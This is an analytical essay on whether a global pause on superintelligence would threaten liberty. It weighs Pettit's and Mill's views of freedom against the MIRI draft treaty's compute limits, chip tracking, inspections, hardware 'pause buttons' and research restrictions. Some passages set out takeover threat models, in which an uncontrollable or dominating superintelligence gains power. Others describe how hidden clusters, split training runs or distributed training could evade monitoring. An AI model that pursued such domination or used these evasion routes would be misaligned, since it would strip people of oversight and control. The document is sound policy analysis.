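Philosophers disagree about what freedom is, and therefore about who threatens it. On the view Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, freedom is non-interference, so people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), thinks this misses something and defines freedom as non-domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes his test, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make.

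Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* show that interference and domination can each occur without the other. In the first, a slave has a kindly master who leaves him alone. He has a good deal of freedom under Berlin's definition because nobody interferes with him, but Pettit regards him as unfree because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. In the second, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob interferes with her when he refuses to return it sooner, but he doesn't dominate her because he is following her instructions.

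If freedom is non-interference, every pause reduces it, because a pause stops laboratories from training models and customers from buying them, even if everyone voted for it. Building superintelligence doesn't immediately take away anyone's freedom. A supporter of a pause can still appeal to non-interference by counting likely future interference, since an uncontrollable system might interfere with everybody forever. They would then be weighing a certain, limited loss now against an uncertain, perhaps total loss later. On this view, people would lose no freedom if the system turned out to be kind and left them alone.

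Under Pettit's definition of freedom as non-domination, a pause need not reduce freedom at all if officials follow public rules, give reasons for their decisions, and answer to citizens who can challenge them. But an agency that could set the limits however it liked would dominate people even if it never abused its power. Joseph Priestley said in the eighteenth century that if the people of England could make the American colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last. Similarly, an agency that could lower a FLOP threshold at will would have power over the owner of a home computer even while the threshold covered only the biggest data centres. A critic who adopts Pettit's definition therefore has to show only that nobody could prevent abuse, without predicting that it will happen.

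The same test counts heavily against building superintelligence without a pause. Elmore and De Simone, who lead the campaign group PauseAI US, imagine a superintelligence that, like the kindly master, wants what is good for people. People defer to it on difficult decisions, then on laws, until it makes all the big decisions and humans have become a domesticated species, perhaps even a happy one. Rost argues that an AI far more capable than its overseers would have this uncontrolled power however well it behaved. A legal right to overrule it would not help people who couldn't do so in practice. The usual republican remedies, such as replacing officials or narrowing their mandate, would not help either, because the domination would come from the gap in ability.

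Rost cautions that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so applying it to superintelligence probably requires new theory. His analysis also covers only an AI with an official role in government and legal limits on its authority, though a private system without such limits would hardly do better.

A company can dominate people too. Hamilton argues that the firms behind social media algorithms already influence what users think and how elections go, that users cannot hold these firms to account, and that national governments struggle to because the firms work across borders. Elmore and De Simone similarly object to a handful of technology billionaires deciding how AI shapes society. A company that takes risks with everyone's future has power even over people who never bought its product.

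Still, non-domination can't be the only thing that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community whose rules regulate life in minute detail, but always fairly and publicly. Nobody in it dominates anyone else, yet most people wouldn't want to live there. A pause could likewise be fully democratic and still restrict people too much.

### Mill and harm to others

The natural precedent for the principle claim is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Building superintelligence plainly concerns others, so it lies outside the private sphere in which Mill thought independence absolute. But he also insisted that harm, or the probability of harm, doesn't always justify interference.

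Mill thought conduct was no longer a matter of individual liberty when it caused "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", but that society could bear "merely contingent" injury for the sake of freedom. His passage on contingent injury is about people who hurt society indirectly by neglecting themselves, and it doesn't permit anyone to run uncertain risks with other people's lives. An opponent of a pause would therefore be stretching it to argue that disaster from superintelligence is merely contingent because it depends on many things that may never happen. But Mill didn't say how well established a "definite risk" has to be, and the evidence on alignment is unsettled enough for both sides to quote him.

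John Stuart Mill argues that if someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, others may seize him and turn him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If a fall is possible but not certain, they should warn him and let him choose, because he is the one who might fall. A developer of superintelligence would be putting everyone else at risk as well.

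Mill also denied that people have a right to sell themselves into slavery, because a principle of freedom can't require that they be free to give up their freedom. If he was right, it is hard to see how a company could have the right to give up everyone else's freedom.

Mill regarded trade as a social act and thought that safety rules for producers raised hardly any question of individual liberty. He wrote that a ban that makes something impossible to buy infringes the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's. By this reasoning, patients or students who could have used the forbidden AI systems would have a better complaint than the companies that make them. Research and publication need separate treatment, since Mill thought the freedom to publish opinions almost as important as freedom of thought.

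### Proportion, and acting before the harm

Supporters of a pause can reply that every law controls people, including building codes and laws against theft. If control were wrong in itself, nobody could defend any law, so the question is whether a pause is proportionate. That depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, how much a pause would reduce it, how many people it would burden, and whether something milder would work as well.

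Calling a pause "control" is not in itself an argument against it, and some opponents object on other grounds. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wants people to take loss of control seriously, especially during testing. But it argues that a failure to contain a frontier model is a reason to build better test environments, and that a pause would cause defenders to lose their technological lead over attackers. Its objection is that a pause would be a disproportionate response, which doesn't depend on any claim about the motives of people who support one.

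But a proportionate rule can still be objectionable. Pettit would object if officials imposed it without giving anyone a chance to contest it. And if people have a right to do something, stopping them may not be justified even when it would do more good than harm, just as a court must not convict an innocent man to prevent a riot.

Critics also reply that most laws punish people for harm they have done, whereas a pause stops them before they have done any. Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) recommends relying on courts and the common law, and developing new rules for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* likewise favours responding to risks as they emerge over limiting computing power in advance. Mill thought governments far more likely to abuse prevention than punishment, because almost anything people do could make some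 crime easier. Prevention is also less fair than punishment in one respect, because a ban restricts even careful people who would never have hurt anyone.

Yet the law already punishes drunk drivers who get home safely and people who store explosives without a licence. Waiting for harm before punishing anyone works when a court can compensate the victims, or at least deter the next offender, but not when the disaster is irreversible. So the strength of this reply depends on whether humans could recover from a loss of control. If they could, as Belrose expects if progress is gradual, courts and new rules might be enough.

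Mill thought the state could act before a crime was committed. If people used poison only for murder, he wrote in *On Liberty*, it would be right to ban its manufacture. Because poison has honest uses, he preferred a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would make honest use expensive and sometimes impossible. Advanced chips also have many honest uses, and a register of large purchases would be close to what he recommended. Superintelligence is harder to classify, because its developers expect enormous benefits from it, while supporters of a pause think a system nobody can control has no safe use.

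### Does a pause control things or persons?

Some supporters present a pause as control over hardware, which sounds milder than control over people. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* finds precedents for direct intervention only in arms and similar technologies, and argues that you can't stop people writing code but can stop them training models by cutting off the chips. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, has gone further and suggested that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips altogether.

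All laws apply to people, but they differ in what officials must watch to enforce them. Here, a rule controls things if officials can enforce it by watching a few objects in a few places, and it controls people if officials have to watch what ordinary people do, say or know. Stopping chip production would require very little monitoring, but it would deprive everyone of whatever the chips would have been used for.

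**Enriched uranium.** Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that bombs need, and weapons makers usually want about 90 per cent. Enrichment takes large, specialised plants, so inspectors can watch those and leave almost everyone else alone. Many pause supporters have this model in mind. Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum sentence in their bill with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But governments also vet nuclear scientists and keep weapon designs secret, so some of the control still falls on people. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One reason to reject it is that North Korea joined that treaty, left and built the bomb. Uranium also differs from compute in that the amount needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same, while the compute needed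 for a model of a given ability keeps falling.

A speed limit controls nearly everyone before anyone gets hurt. Hardly anybody calls it tyranny, because the restriction is small, applies to everyone and still lets drivers get where they are going. Restricting people in advance is therefore not oppressive in itself, but enforcement can make it so. A police officer with a radar gun sees cars on a public road, while a tracker in every car would give the state a record of everyone's movements, even if the limit stayed the same. Proposals to pace AI are something like a speed limit, and people who make the effect claim are worried about enforcement that resembles the tracker.

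**A ban on a kind of laboratory experiment.** Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The ban controls people and restricts inquiry itself. But it is narrow, since few laboratories do this work and they need a licence anyway, and the 14-day limit is clear. A ban on superintelligence would also restrict research, but nobody can say at what point a training run would break it. That vagueness would give officials the discretion that worries Pettit, and cautious researchers would stop well short of the limit.

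**A ban on encryption.** Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. Of the four, a ban on it is the harshest control over people, even though it appears to target only software. Anyone can copy the software for free, so officials could enforce the ban only by looking into everyone's phones. The ban would also take away a defence against those officials. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Julian Assange's view that privacy activists can't trust governments to keep their own rules and so need cryptographic tools under their own control. Pettit calls this sort of protection "antipower". Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes an AI moratorium and wants developers to train models that respect liberty instead.

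A pause resembles an encryption ban more closely when it covers smaller computers. A limit on training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars doesn't take anything from people's homes. If the limit ever had to cover ordinary computers, officials might confiscate tools that people were using to protect themselves from the government.

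## What enforcing a pause would require

How many people a pause would control depends on details that open letters leave out, such as how many chips a person may own, who inspects data centres and what happens to a country that refuses to join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough treatment of these details so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has 15 articles with a commentary on each. Under the treaty, the halt could last for decades, though people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers best guesses and concede that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

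### Limits on training

The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Developers would need permission for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but the draft limits operations because developers can estimate them before training, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities that early.

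The ban would have applied to models that already existed when it was written. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep running those models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 further operations to improve one.

A developer who wanted to train in the middle band would first give officials supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, the two countries that would run the treaty at first, would have to be on site and approve the training in writing, and either country could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list and would have to stop if officials saw worrying abilities. A French company training a mid-sized chatbot would need the consent of two foreign governments.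 Officials could exempt work they considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

These rules bind smaller laboratories as well as giant ones. The draft counts computing power in Nvidia H100 chips, and 16 of them could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A hobbyist is unlikely to do that by accident, but a university group or a start-up might do it routinely.

### Finding and watching the chips

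Officials can't enforce a limit on training if developers can hide the computers. The draft therefore requires anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. But a university department or a small firm could easily have three standard eight-chip servers in one building, which would exceed the threshold. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster would probably have to move it to a larger site and use it over the internet, as cloud customers do.

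Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because so few would take two years to reach the banned amount. The table gives their estimates of how fast clusters of different sizes could reach each limit and when authorities would find them, counting from the day the treaty takes effect.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
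| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any data centre in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. At the speed the table assumes, it would pass the limit in about 11 minutes. Monthly inspections could not catch that in time, so the draft calls for constant monitoring.

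Sites of that size are easy to find because they show up in satellite images and need heavy power lines. Clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are much harder to find. Authorities would go through several years of sales records, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and run sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips. They might also inspect aluminium smelters, in case someone had secretly converted one into a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones, which is more believable.

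At the biggest sites, enforcement would mean control over things rather than people, since officials need to watch only a few buildings. To find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, they would have to question people and study what they have bought. One measure might reach even further, because from the first day, any chip that received a performance or security update would also have to receive software that tracks its location. The draft makes no exception for people who own only one or two chips. The draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that people could convert to AI work, so on a broad reading the rule might cover a gaming computer.

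Chip makers would face the tightest rules, but only a few companies make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and no one could sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. The two leading governments could also cap how many chips the world made each year.

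Data-centre operators would have to prove continuously that their chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers some precedent for such close supervision, as it keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Ordinary users could go on using chatbots, but few better ones would appear, and users might lose a service even if nobody had broken a rule.

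This light treatment of users depends on an assumption that is now less plausible. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors would need to look only for training. They added that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people used it, with more invasive measures. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that this point is close. A pause that began in 2027 would probably have to control more people than the one they drafted, because someone would have to check what people ask their models to do.

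The chip limit also becomes harder to enforce over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a single H100 could do more than 16 could at the start. They propose slowing this by restricting research into better training methods, and they consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable even if it were possible.

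### Inspections, sanctions and force

If a country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused country would have 24 hours to open the site, and would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year. But each inspection would need approval from both the United States and China, so either could block inspections of its own sites. Their intelligence agencies would presumably keep spying on each other. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

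Penalties would start with visa bans, frozen assets and trade sanctions, which can hurt a whole population. If those failed, or there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacking member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Countries that never joined could face the same penalties and attacks. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters.

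The draft therefore depends on governments being willing to risk war to stop a training run. Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat deters cheating better than an implied one, and that rules on proportionality and purpose would limit abuse. But a nuclear-armed country might doubt that anyone would bomb it, and the threat would then work mainly against weaker countries.

### Less demanding designs

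Building enforcement into the chips would reduce the number of inspectors needed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would make a chip slow down or stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate remotely. Developers could build a basic version of the pause button within a year by changing the chips' built-in software, but a well-funded cheat might alter that software or forge a licence.

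A sturdier design would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor would count the chip's operations and pass a receipt to the next chip, so the receipts would add up to the total for the whole training run. Without them, a developer could split one large run into many small ones, each under the limit. This design needs several years of research.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider limiting how many chips people can link together, but are less hopeful about it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across sites with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed and lost little performance. That result is also a problem for the slow cables in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

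A laboratory would probably prefer needing a licence to having an inspector read its training data. But the pause button gives whoever issues the licences great power over chip owners. An official could refuse to renew a licence because of a chip's location or its links to a "disallowed actor". On Pettit's view, officials with this power would dominate owners who could not challenge a refusal. The pause button would also require a global register of chips and identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power.

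The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 rather than ban it. The group recommends this approach, which it calls Plan A. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes rapid growth in the early 2030s, then a pause in the middle of the decade, once models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment. Governments would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips at audited "whitesites". The necessary technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes it would take people roughly ten years to build up large amounts of computing power that nobody could track.

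Plan A bans much less than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the slowdown would still leave only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. But the enforcement measures are similar. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, lists chip tracking, monitoring of data centres, controls on training runs and audit rights. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that the plan allows wider restrictions if consumer demand for computing power grows rapidly.

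The missing 1.5 per cent of chips could matter a great deal. That share of Colossus 2 alone is about 22,000 chips, enough to pass the 10^24 limit in half a day. Plan A can tolerate hidden chips better than a strict ban can, because it lets the declared projects advance too, and a small secret project would have trouble overtaking them.

Placing evaluators inside companies would restrict the fewest people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would station American and Chinese auditors at high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. Amodei's call for outside inspection is milder because developers could continue training. Evaluators could see how a company tests its models and whether it acts on the results, without anyone tracking chips or questioning cooling technicians. METR's reviewers lacked that kind of access and had only Anthropic's own report to work from.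 But evaluators can't inspect projects at sites they don't know about, and they can only report what they find unless governments give them the power to stop a training run.

### Bostrom's three forms of pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares three ways a pause could come about, which differ mainly in who forces whom to stop. Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good late, when researchers have a nearly finished system to test.

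In the mildest form, the leading developer uses some of its lead to hold back its own system for extra safety work. This requires no new agency or chip register, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The pause affects only the company's staff, investors and customers, all of whom chose to deal with the company. But leads are short. Bostrom puts the current one at a few months at most and says it is unclear who holds it.

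A government moratorium stops every developer in a country, whether or not they agree. It can last longer than a voluntary pause, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to last too long if an angry popular movement brings it about than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. He worries especially that an exemption for national security would move the work from companies to the armed forces, where it would be more secret, more focused on weapons and more useful to anyone planning a coup. A rule that let developers proceed once they met safety standards might be better in theory, but he doubts that officials could write precise enough standards.

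An international prohibition could close the military loophole if it covered every country's frontier projects and inspectors could check them. But developers would have nowhere else to go, so a mistaken ban would be much harder to escape. Bostrom fears that the enforcement system might eventually lead to global totalitarianism. If countries enforced the ban loosely to avoid this, AI would advance only in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states. He also suggests a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

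Coercion clearly increases as a pause widens from one company's own restraint to a worldwide ban, but not all the side effects increase with it. Militarisation, for example, is a bigger danger under a national moratorium than under a well-inspected international one. The full benefit of inspection is hard to get, however, because countries guard their sensitive military and intelligence sites, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to them.

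Some of the harms on Bostrom's list could follow from merely campaigning for a pause:

- Governments might notice how important AI is and race harder.
- If no pause came and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to warnings.
- Some campaigners might turn violent, and the subject might become too polarised for careful laws.
- AI companies might close ranks, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

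Other risks would come from the pause itself. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Badly written rules could slow useful products with paperwork without reducing the real risks. Countries might accuse each other of cheating, and the accusations might lead to conflict. A pause could also cause a recession, and people who were poorer and more pessimistic might fight harder over resources. It would prolong any dangers that better AI could have reduced. It might create a compute overhang or, in the extreme case, last until superintelligence could run on home computers that no one could govern.

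Finally, a pause meant to be short might never end. Bostrom compares resuming to getting into cold water, where a swimmer who always prefers to wait another minute never goes in. Officials might likewise find a reason to wait each time the date to restart AI development arrived.

He calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Strict enforcement makes cheating less likely but tyranny more likely, so adding up all the dangers as though one pause would cause them all would overstate the risk. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign for a pause fails.

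### Defining what is banned

Lawmakers could ban superintelligence itself or the steps that lead to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition describes what the draft's supporters fear, but a court could hardly apply it. A prosecutor couldn't prove what such a system would be able to do before anyone built it, and a trial afterwards might be too late.

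The draft therefore bans precursors, including large training runs and anything else that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. It also treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the company is training a weather model.

A numerical limit restrains officials because developers can check for themselves whether they comply. But such limits go out of date quickly in AI, so somebody needs the power to change them. Under the draft, one official, the director-general of the treaty's technical body, could immediately change the training limits, the chip limit and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The commentary already mentions lowering the chip limit from 16 to 8, which would leave a lawful owner of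 12 chips with an undeclared cluster.

Definitions are even easier to stretch than numbers. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need to change to exclude spellcheckers. They want it broad so that developers can't avoid the pause by inventing a different kind of AI, but that breadth also lets officials decide what counts as AI.

Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is a debate from November 2025 on this problem. Tegmark is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed a ban. He argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. His example was a system that had solved the major open problems in mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer and sped up AI research. He expected one by about 2030 and thought it need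 not threaten anybody, but that a statute might well forbid it. In practice, he predicted, the law would just ban whatever came two versions after the current model. He also argued that researchers would still have to build parts of the forbidden system to learn whether it was safe, so an officially approved group would end up with a monopoly.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration would list the harms that society won't accept, and companies would have to show that their systems were unlikely to cause them. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A general duty to test for side effects would have covered it, without a special ban on drugs that stop babies' arms from growing. Tegmark wrongly said that the drug had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but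 the true history supports his argument better. Most of the drug's victims, some 10,000 or more, were in other countries, partly because an American regulator had held up approval and asked for more safety data.

Ball answered that regulators don't ask companies to prove a negative. Aviation officials check many specific claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, rather than requiring proof that an aircraft will never crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that regulators set an overall target and leave the method to the company. For example, a reactor's designer must show by calculation that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. But nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence, so an official would have to judge whether the company's argument was good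 enough. Tegmark's approach removes the vague word from the statute but leaves the regulator with much of the same discretion.

Ball worried more about how far this discretion would spread. Because AI affects nearly every trade, he expected voters and established industries to demand that the regulator prevent job losses as well as catastrophes. Companies threatened by AI could then use the safety agency to stop competition. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". In the debate, he preferred to rely mainly on lawsuits against reckless developers. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that lawsuits don't work for extinction, and that disasters too large for any company to pay for are a classic reason to make policy in advance. But he said there was still no persuasive account of how AI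 would cause extinction, and thought governments could deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons without a broad new regulator.

Congress could meet part of Ball's objection by giving the agency a short, closed list of harms, such as loss of control and mass-casualty weapons, and by letting companies appeal to a court when the agency went beyond that list. But Ball predicts that democratic politics would lead later lawmakers to add to it.

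## Limits on research, publication and private computing

Limits on chips and training runs would hold back AI only as long as dangerous models needed many chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, by redesigning the network, choosing better training data or wasting less of each chip's time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months. A pause lasting several years would therefore have to cover research as well as data centres.

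### How quickly a chip limit wears out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows 16 chips. If computing needs fell threefold a year, the same work would take about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years, and 0.6 of a chip after three. The treaty would have to lower its limit at the same rate to keep its original protection.

The limit on training weakens over time in the same way. A model that now takes 10^24 operations to train, the point at which the draft's ban begins, would take only 10^22 after about four years. The draft requires no permission for runs smaller than 10^22.

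Such a model wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they thought models below it were safe given the methods of 2025, so the limit starts with a safety margin, though nobody knows how large. If the smallest dangerous training run would take 10^27 operations with today's methods, and that number fell to a third each year, it would drop below the limit after a little over six years. A secret group with 16 chips would then need another two years to finish the run.

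But progress isn't always steady. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials could lower the limits on a schedule to keep up with steady progress, but they might get little warning of a jump like this.

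The rate may also be higher than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) puts the current rate at around tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold for recent models and forecast about 20-fold for the following year. The table applies several of these rates to the draft's limits.

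| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips that match the original 16 after one year | After two years | Time for a 10^24 run to shrink to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 4 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.16 | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.27 | 0.004 | 1.1 years |

The faster rates measure how quickly the cost of matching an existing model's abilities falls. Developers often do this by training a small model on the output of a larger one. During a pause, nobody would have a model stronger than the best existing AI to copy, so the same methods would help a secret group catch up with that AI much more than they would help it build superintelligence.

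Governments would have to choose between restricting research, monitoring ever smaller computers and accepting that the pause will expire. Expiry hardly matters for a short pause. During the 90-day wait that Amodei suggested, computing needs would fall by about a quarter if they fell threefold a year, and by about 43 per cent if they fell tenfold. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects governments to need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

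Monitoring smaller computers quickly becomes difficult. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 chips, which is half the draft's limit. Barnett suggests governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centres instead. Internet providers could also look for traffic that suggests someone is training a model across many small sites. A start-up or a university group might then be unable to own the machines it works on, and internet providers would inspect traffic from people who have nothing to do with AI.

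*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another plan from the institute, expresses hope that consumer computers could stay exempt, unless dangerous models had already spread or needed very little computing. Barnett thinks control through chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Restricting a fairly small number of researchers is partly a way to avoid monitoring everyone else's computers.

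### What the draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise get round the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

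Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would remain legal. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must prevent. It could also restrict other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The larger permitted training runs could use only approved methods, so a new method in their code would be evidence of forbidden research.

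These rules cover speech as well as experiments. Governments could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, and they would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing it. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publication and funding, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. They leave the penalties to each country but think these may need to be severe. In a footnote, they raise the idea of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

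Officials would often find it hard to tell whether a project was safety research or would make AI much more capable. Safety researchers did much of the early work on training models with people's ratings, hoping to make the models follow human wishes. The same technique helped turn language models into popular products. An official classifying that research in advance could reasonably have put it in either category.

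The number of people affected depends on how broad a group officials cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge. Overall, they estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them individually.

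American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones. A researcher's own government could send an observer to watch for misconduct. Officials would also track where these people worked. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, and whistleblowers could report them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to rely partly on incentives. They cite a centre set up in 1994 that employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful work, giving them less reason to sell their skills.

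They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they are "not excited about the prospect". But they argue that AI improves through both computing power and better methods, so it would keep improving if governments limited only one. They hope the limits would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the limits may have to be fairly broad within it.

### How closely officials would watch researchers

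Scher has since listed 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Some would require little of researchers, such as secure channels for whistleblowers or signed statements from several employees that their organisation is obeying the rules. Others would change researchers' daily work. High-risk researchers might have to register their plans beforehand, submit their results before publishing them and use work devices that inspectors monitor. In stricter versions they would work in secure rooms without their own phones. Investigators could also use search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, though scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

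Scher suggests ways to limit the intrusion. AI software could review an organisation's code and tell inspectors only whether it appeared to break the rules, so that no outsider would read the code itself. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve searches. But he admits that without adequate safeguards governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A list of everyone able to advance AI, with their employers and unpublished work, would help a government intimidate its scientists.

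### Would research continue on private machines?

Critics doubt that any of this would work, because AI research needs little equipment. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, argues that people can do research at the kitchen table with a gaming PC, and that this research would surpass today's leading work within months if regulations stopped the professionals. The timing is a guess, but there is evidence for the general point. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop 36 improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of 8 H100s would have allowed about half of them.

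The transformer took so little computing power to invent that no limit in the draft would have come close to stopping the work. Its designers trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 could repeat those calculations in about 11 hours.

Private researchers would also start with good tools. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. With only a few chips, people can't retrain these models extensively, but they can use them to write code and plan experiments. Once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any human experts, so officials will have far fewer people to interview.

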